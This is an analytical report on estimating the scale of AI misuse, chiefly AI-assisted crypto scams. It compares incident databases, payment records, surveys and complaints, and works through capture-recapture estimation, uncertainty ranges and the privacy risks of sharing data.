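According to Booth, AIID reports of malicious people using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Three things can raise such a count:

> recorded cases = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that reach the list

If each of these doubled, the count would rise eightfold, but actual harm would rise fourfold. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents.

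Claims based on the lists can also become stronger as they spread. Abraham and colleagues describe how an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud happening "on an industrial scale".

Dividing the count by the number of users adjusts for growth in use, but not for changes in reporting. It can also hide growing harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100 of them fraudsters, and later has three million users, 200 of them fraudsters. The rate per user has fallen by a third, but the number of fraudsters has doubled. For fraud, a better denominator would be the number of people scammers approach, but nobody records it.

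Dividing the number of reported incidents by the total volume of AI news adjusts for journalists' general interest in AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But more stories about share prices or new models would lower that share even if the amount of misuse stayed the same. The adjustment also doesn't correct for editors becoming more interested in deepfakes and less interested in other harms.

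Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust a count of 296 deepfake incidents for use and attention. They measured use by how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and attention by Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted series rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high until the data ended in September 2025.

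This is a useful warning against using the raw count to date a change, but both adjustments are weak. Someone who buys a fake nude from a website has no reason to visit GitHub. People may also search for deepfakes more often because deepfakes are harming more people, in which case adjusting for searches removes some of the real increase.

### What the lists do better than payment records

A single detailed case can show how a crime worked. Marchal and colleagues describe an employee who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated versions of several coworkers. The bank's record would show an employee making a transfer. The news report of the case also shows where a check, such as calling one of those coworkers on a known number, might have stopped the fraud.

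The lists can also reveal new kinds of misuse. Marchal and colleagues found people cloning voice actors' voices and making the clones read out the actors' home addresses. One case is enough to show this happens, whereas an analyst searching payment records would first need to know which tool or seller to look for. Similarly, Incident 898 could lead an analyst to look for intermediaries that sell stolen access.

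The lists also include harm that nobody paid for. Marchal and colleagues' cases include fake calls in President Biden's voice, apparently meant to discourage people from voting, and a fake racist recording of a school principal. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers only after a public outcry, so subscription records would have missed many of the people who made these images for free.

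Matching these cases to payment records is often impossible, because more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton explains that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the scam. Without the tool's name, an analyst can't tell which company's bills or logs to check.

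## Combining the sources into one estimate

Payment records, company logs, complaints, surveys and news reports each miss different people, which makes them useful for checking one another.

| Source | What it counts | Whom or what it misses | Which way it errs | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Payments to sellers of AI tools, or from victims to criminals | Free use, customers of resellers, unidentified crypto addresses | Too low for users; too high for harm if it includes lawful customers | Sellers' income, scam takings, monthly changes |
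| Telemetry | Accounts that a company flags or bans | Offenders the detectors miss, models on users' own computers | Too high if nobody reviews the flags; too low if only confirmed cases count | The rate of misuse on one service |
| Complaints | Reports from people who think they are victims | Victims who stay silent or don't notice the AI | Too low for losses; either way for AI's share | Large losses, types of fraud |
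| Surveys | Answers from a sample of people | Victims who don't know, rare large losses | Often too high for rare crimes; either way for money | The number of people harmed |
| Incident databases | Cases that reach the news | Ordinary victims, undetected crimes | Far too low for totals; trends follow the news | How a crime works, new kinds of misuse |

Adding the five totals would count many crimes more than once. A single crypto scam could appear in a tracing firm's total, an AI company's bans, an FBI complaint and a news database. It is better to use each source for the part of the calculation it measures best.

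### A test on lawful businesses

Researchers can rarely check whether payment data on misuse are accurate. Lawful business use of AI is easier to check, because most firms have little reason to hide it.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes an index based on more than 85,000 American firms. It counts a firm as using AI in a given month if the firm paid for an AI product that month. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, puts the share of firms using AI in October at 56.8%.

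The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the results, gives 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. The rate of AI use in the payment data is therefore 2.3 times the survey's rate.

The Bureau's recent change to its question doesn't explain the gap. An executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% with the new wording.

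We would expect the payment data to give the lower figure. A firm whose staff use only free chatbots, or pay for AI through personal accounts, should answer yes to the Bureau but doesn't count in Ramp's index.

Ramp's customers are larger than most American firms, and large firms use more AI. But the gap remains when we compare firms of similar size.

| Firm size | Paid for AI (Ramp, September) | Used AI (Census, average of six surveys to 4 October) |
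|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.0% | 21% to 23% |
| Medium | 62.5% | 24% to 28% |
| Large | 65.7% | 34% to 41% |

The size groups don't match exactly, since Ramp's small firms have up to 24 employees and the Census firms shown here as small have up to 19. Even if all of Ramp's customers were small, its September rate would fall only from 55.9% to 50.0%. Firm size therefore explains about six points of the 31-point gap between the two sources.

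The mix of industries doesn't explain the gap between the two sources either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that around 14% of retailers used AI in the spring. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 44% of its retail customers paid for AI.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of firm that chooses Ramp. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses and also describes them as high-growth. A firm that manages its spending with new software is presumably more likely than other firms to buy a chatbot subscription.

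The survey probably misses some users too. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's finding that some people answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting when interviewed. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the Bureau broadened the question.

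The new question may still be too vague. In European surveys, which list eight AI technologies and ask about each, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Applying that relationship to American data gives a rate of 34% for early 2025 and 45% for October 2025. The true rate could therefore be well above the Bureau's, although the gap between these two estimates is a reason to doubt the method.

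The estimated rate of AI use also depends on the method of counting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

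Payment data did better at showing the direction of change. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Ramp's rate rose from 46.6% to 56.8%, and the Census rate rose from about 18% to 25%. But Ramp's rate was about 2.6 times the Census rate in December, and dividing its October rate by 2.6 gives 21.8%, about an eighth below the Census rate for that month. Ramp's sample also grew from over 50,000 firms in its spring report to over 85,000 in the autumn, so new customers could account for part of the increase in its rate.

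Total spending would be harder to estimate than the number of users. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. If these firms made up 2% of a sample instead of 1%, the sample would overstate total spending by about 80%, but the estimated number of users would hardly change.

An analyst who estimates overall misuse from one payment company's customers should allow for an error of at least a factor of two. Criminals also hide what they buy, which could make the error larger.

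### Estimation from overlapping lists

Analysts can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose an AI company bans 800 scam groups and a tracing firm finds 500 through their payments, with 40 groups on both lists. The company has banned 40 of the 500 traced groups, or 8%. If it has banned 8% of all groups, there must be 10,000:

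> 800 × 500 / 40 = 10,000

The two lists together contain only 1,260 groups, so the estimate implies that nearly nine in ten are still unknown. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. With an expected overlap of 40, the actual overlap could easily be from 28 to 52, which would give estimates from about 14,000 down to 7,700.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a traced group is no more likely than any other to be banned. Large groups may break this assumption because they open more accounts and receive more payments. The tracing firm may also have started from addresses the AI company gave it.

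Suppose there are really 20,000 groups. The company has banned 800 of them, or 4%, so we would expect 20 of the 500 traced groups to be on its list. But if traced groups are twice as likely as the average group to be banned, the overlap will be 40, the same as before, and the estimate will still be 10,000, half the true number.

Missed matches cause the opposite error. The AI company identifies a group by its email addresses and cards, while the tracing firm identifies it by its crypto addresses. If 80 groups are on both lists but the analyst recognises only 40, the correct estimate is 800 × 500 / 80, or 5,000, not 10,000. The analyst couldn't tell from the three original numbers alone whether the true total was 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000.

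Both lists also have to use the same unit. If the company banned 800 accounts that belonged to only 200 groups, the estimate would be 200 × 500 / 40, or 2,500.

A third list can help test whether the first two are related. Suppose victims' complaints identify 200 groups, of which the AI company has banned 40 and the tracing firm has found 30. If being banned and being traced were unrelated, about six of the 200 would be on both lists (20% of 30). If 12 are, traced groups are about twice as likely to be banned as the 200 groups overall, and the analyst should double the estimate to 20,000. That correction assumes the groups in the complaints are typical, and 12 groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

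Some groups may not appear in any source. A gang that runs a free model on its own computer and takes payment in gift cards can't appear on either of the first two lists, and the estimate will probably leave out most such gangs.

### AI-assisted crypto scams in 2025

Enough figures have been published on crypto scams to attempt an estimate in dollars. The calculation multiplies the money scammers took by the share they took with the help of AI, then by the share of that AI-assisted money they would not have taken without AI.

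| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken by crypto scams worldwide | $14 billion | $22 billion | $35 billion |
| Share taken with the help of AI | 6% | 23% | 90% |
| Share of that money that depended on AI | 5% | 17% | 60% |

Each middle value is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The first row runs from the total Chainalysis had found to TRM Labs' total. FBI complaints suggest the low end is too low. In 2025, people mostly in the United States reported $11.4 billion in crypto losses to the FBI, an amount equal to 81% of Chainalysis's worldwide total. The FBI's figure covers any complaint that mentions cryptocurrency, including extortion and data breaches. But crypto investment fraud alone came to $7.2 billion, about half of the worldwide total, and most fraud victims never file a complaint.

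The low value in the second row is the FBI's figure for the share of crypto losses in AI-related complaints, which is 5.8% in one of its tables and 6.5% in another. The true share could be lower if many victims mentioned AI by mistake, but it is probably much higher, because victims rarely notice when a scammer uses a chatbot. The high value is based on interviews in which all 34 scam insiders reported using ChatGPT, with some allowance for operations unlike theirs.

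The third row is the hardest to fill in. The high value comes from the phishing experiment in which AI personalisation accounted for 20% to 60% of clicks when the alternative was a generic email. When the alternative was a skilled person, AI did no better or did worse, so the low value could reasonably be zero. The table uses 5% instead, based on a judgment that AI brought in at least some extra money by letting scammers write to more people. None of the experiments measured money. The table leaves out Chainalysis's comparison of scams with and without links to AI vendors, because larger groups may simply buy more AI.

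Multiplying the middle values gives about $0.9 billion. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly $130 million to $6 billion. If all three inputs are too high or too low together, the answer could be as low as $42 million or as high as $19 billion.

The next table shows how much the range would narrow if the analyst knew one input exactly.

| Input known exactly | Remaining uncertainty, either way |
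|---|---|
| None | A factor of 6.6 |
| Money taken by scams | A factor of 6.3 |
| Share taken with the help of AI | A factor of 3.8 |
| Share of that money that depended on AI | A factor of 4.2 |

The share taken with the help of AI widens the range slightly more than any other input, but this ranking depends on the 5% floor in the third row. If the floor were 3%, the effect of AI would widen the range most. In either case, settling the disagreement between Chainalysis and TRM Labs would barely narrow it.

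The second and third inputs probably don't vary independently. If "with the help of AI" means using a convincing deepfake, few scams qualify, but many of those may depend on it. If it includes using a chatbot to correct a message, nearly all scams qualify, but most would have worked anyway. A narrow definition might give 6% × 60%, or 3.6% of all takings, and a broad one 90% × 5%, or 4.5%. If takings are $22 billion, the estimates are about $0.8 billion and $1 billion.

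That agreement is partly a coincidence of the chosen numbers. If 90% of the money involved AI and 60% of it depended on AI, the same takings would imply $12 billion. The most defensible figure to publish would be "somewhere between $130 million and $6 billion, and possibly close to zero", with the inputs printed beside it so that readers can replace any they disagree with.

### What data sharing would add

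No single organisation can see both a scammer's use of AI and the money it brought in. Burns Koven told the Senate that scammers exploit the "disjointed, siloed" way governments and companies respond, and recommended sharing more information. Chainalysis would presumably gain business from this, but better sharing would also improve the weakest parts of the estimate.

Matching AI companies' bans to bank and ledger records would let researchers count the groups on both lists while missing fewer matches. It would also reveal AI subscriptions that scammers bought by card. Researchers could then compare a group's takings before and after it first paid for any AI service, instead of relying on the few purchases visible on the ledger.

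Outside auditors could measure the share of scams that use AI. Suppose investigators pose as victims in 500 active scams, sampled so that scams with larger takings are more likely to be chosen. They include an unusual phrase in each conversation, and AI companies search their logs for it. If the companies find 300 of the phrases, at least about 60% (give or take four percentage points) of the money goes to scams that use those companies' models. Scams that use other models could raise the share. Replacing the 6% to 90% range with one from 56% to 100% would cut the overall uncertainty from a factor of 6.6 to just under 4.

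Auditors would also need random samples of unflagged accounts to estimate how many offenders a company missed.

How much privacy people lose depends on what each organisation shares. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and their bank records can be just as revealing. An estimate needs only totals, such as the number of groups on both lists and their median takings. Cryptographic methods can count the entries that two lists share without either side seeing the other's list. Replacing each email address with a scrambled code protects people much less, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can scramble those too and look for matches. Very small totals can also identify people. If a local bank has only one match, its staff may be able to guess who it is.

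Sharing names risks false accusations. If an AI company sent banks the names of 1,080 flagged users, only 80 of them real offenders, and the banks closed all their accounts, more than nine in ten of the people affected would be innocent. Companies do sometimes send such lists. Amazon, for example, retracted 99.6% of its reports to NCMEC.

Requiring a second piece of evidence would help, but less than it might seem. Suppose the banks act only if a flagged person also has a payment linked to a scam. Forty of the 80 offenders might meet this test, along with one innocent person whose payment the tracing firm labelled wrongly. But scam victims also have payments linked to scams, and some paste a scammer's messages into a chatbot to ask whether the messages are genuine. If 20 of the innocent people flagged were such victims, they would be a third of the 61 people who met the test. Checking who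 sent the money and who received it would clear most of them, though not those who had unknowingly passed on money for the scammers.

False matches do little damage to a statistic because analysts can estimate how common they are and subtract them, but a false match on an enforcement list can cause someone to lose their bank account. Organisations that share data for research should therefore agree in advance not to act against anyone because of a match unless a separate investigation supports it.

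### A checklist for published figures

Five questions will expose most of the errors in published estimates of AI misuse.

1. What did the source count? Reports, accounts, addresses, people and dollars are different things, and a projection is different from a count.
2. What is the denominator? Ramp's spring report says that more than half of "U.S. businesses" pay for AI, but the percentage is a share of Ramp's customers.
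3. What is the error rate? A low false positive rate says nothing about how many cases the source missed.
4. What is the comparison group? Two years, countries or groups of criminals may differ in more ways than their use of AI.
5. Who gains from the number? An interest doesn't make a figure wrong, but it is a good reason to check the first four answers.

Marrinan's comparison of FBI and tracing-firm totals for 2024 is a useful test case. Marrinan gives the FBI's figure for "crypto-related scam losses" as $16.6 billion, which is 67% above Chainalysis's estimate and 55% above TRM Labs'. Marrinan then scales up the $16.6 billion to allow for the 85% of fraud victims who never report the crime, and concludes that true losses could be as high as $110 billion.

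Asking the first question reveals a serious mistake. The FBI's annual report lists $16.6 billion as the losses from all internet crime in 2024, including crimes that didn't involve cryptocurrency. The FBI also reports that crypto losses rose by 22% in 2025 to $11.37 billion, which implies about $9.3 billion for 2024.

| | As published | With the FBI's crypto losses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI figure for 2024 | $16.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
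| Compared with Chainalysis | 67% higher | 6% lower |
| Compared with TRM Labs | 55% higher | 13% lower |
| Scaled up for unreported crime | $110 billion | $62 billion |

The gap that the article was meant to explain disappears. Even the $9.3 billion includes non-scam crimes in which the victim mentioned cryptocurrency.

The denominator is also wrong, because the calculation divides dollars by a share of victims. If victims who didn't complain lost a fifth as much on average as those who did, the total would be about $20 billion instead of $62 billion.

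Marrinan reports error rates better, giving both the false positive rates and the coverage from the study of Chainalysis's labels, although that study did not include any scams.

Another difference is that the FBI hears mainly from Americans, while the tracing firms count payments from victims worldwide. If complaints mostly from one country nearly equal the firms' worldwide totals, the firms are probably missing a lot. Marrinan's broader argument that their totals are too low may therefore be right, even though the $16.6 billion figure doesn't support it.

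Marrinan runs a consulting firm and was writing for compliance professionals, whose field benefits from concern about financial crime. Nothing suggests that the error was deliberate. Others benefit from smaller numbers, and Marrinan complains that the cryptocurrency ATM industry has quoted earlier reports out of context.
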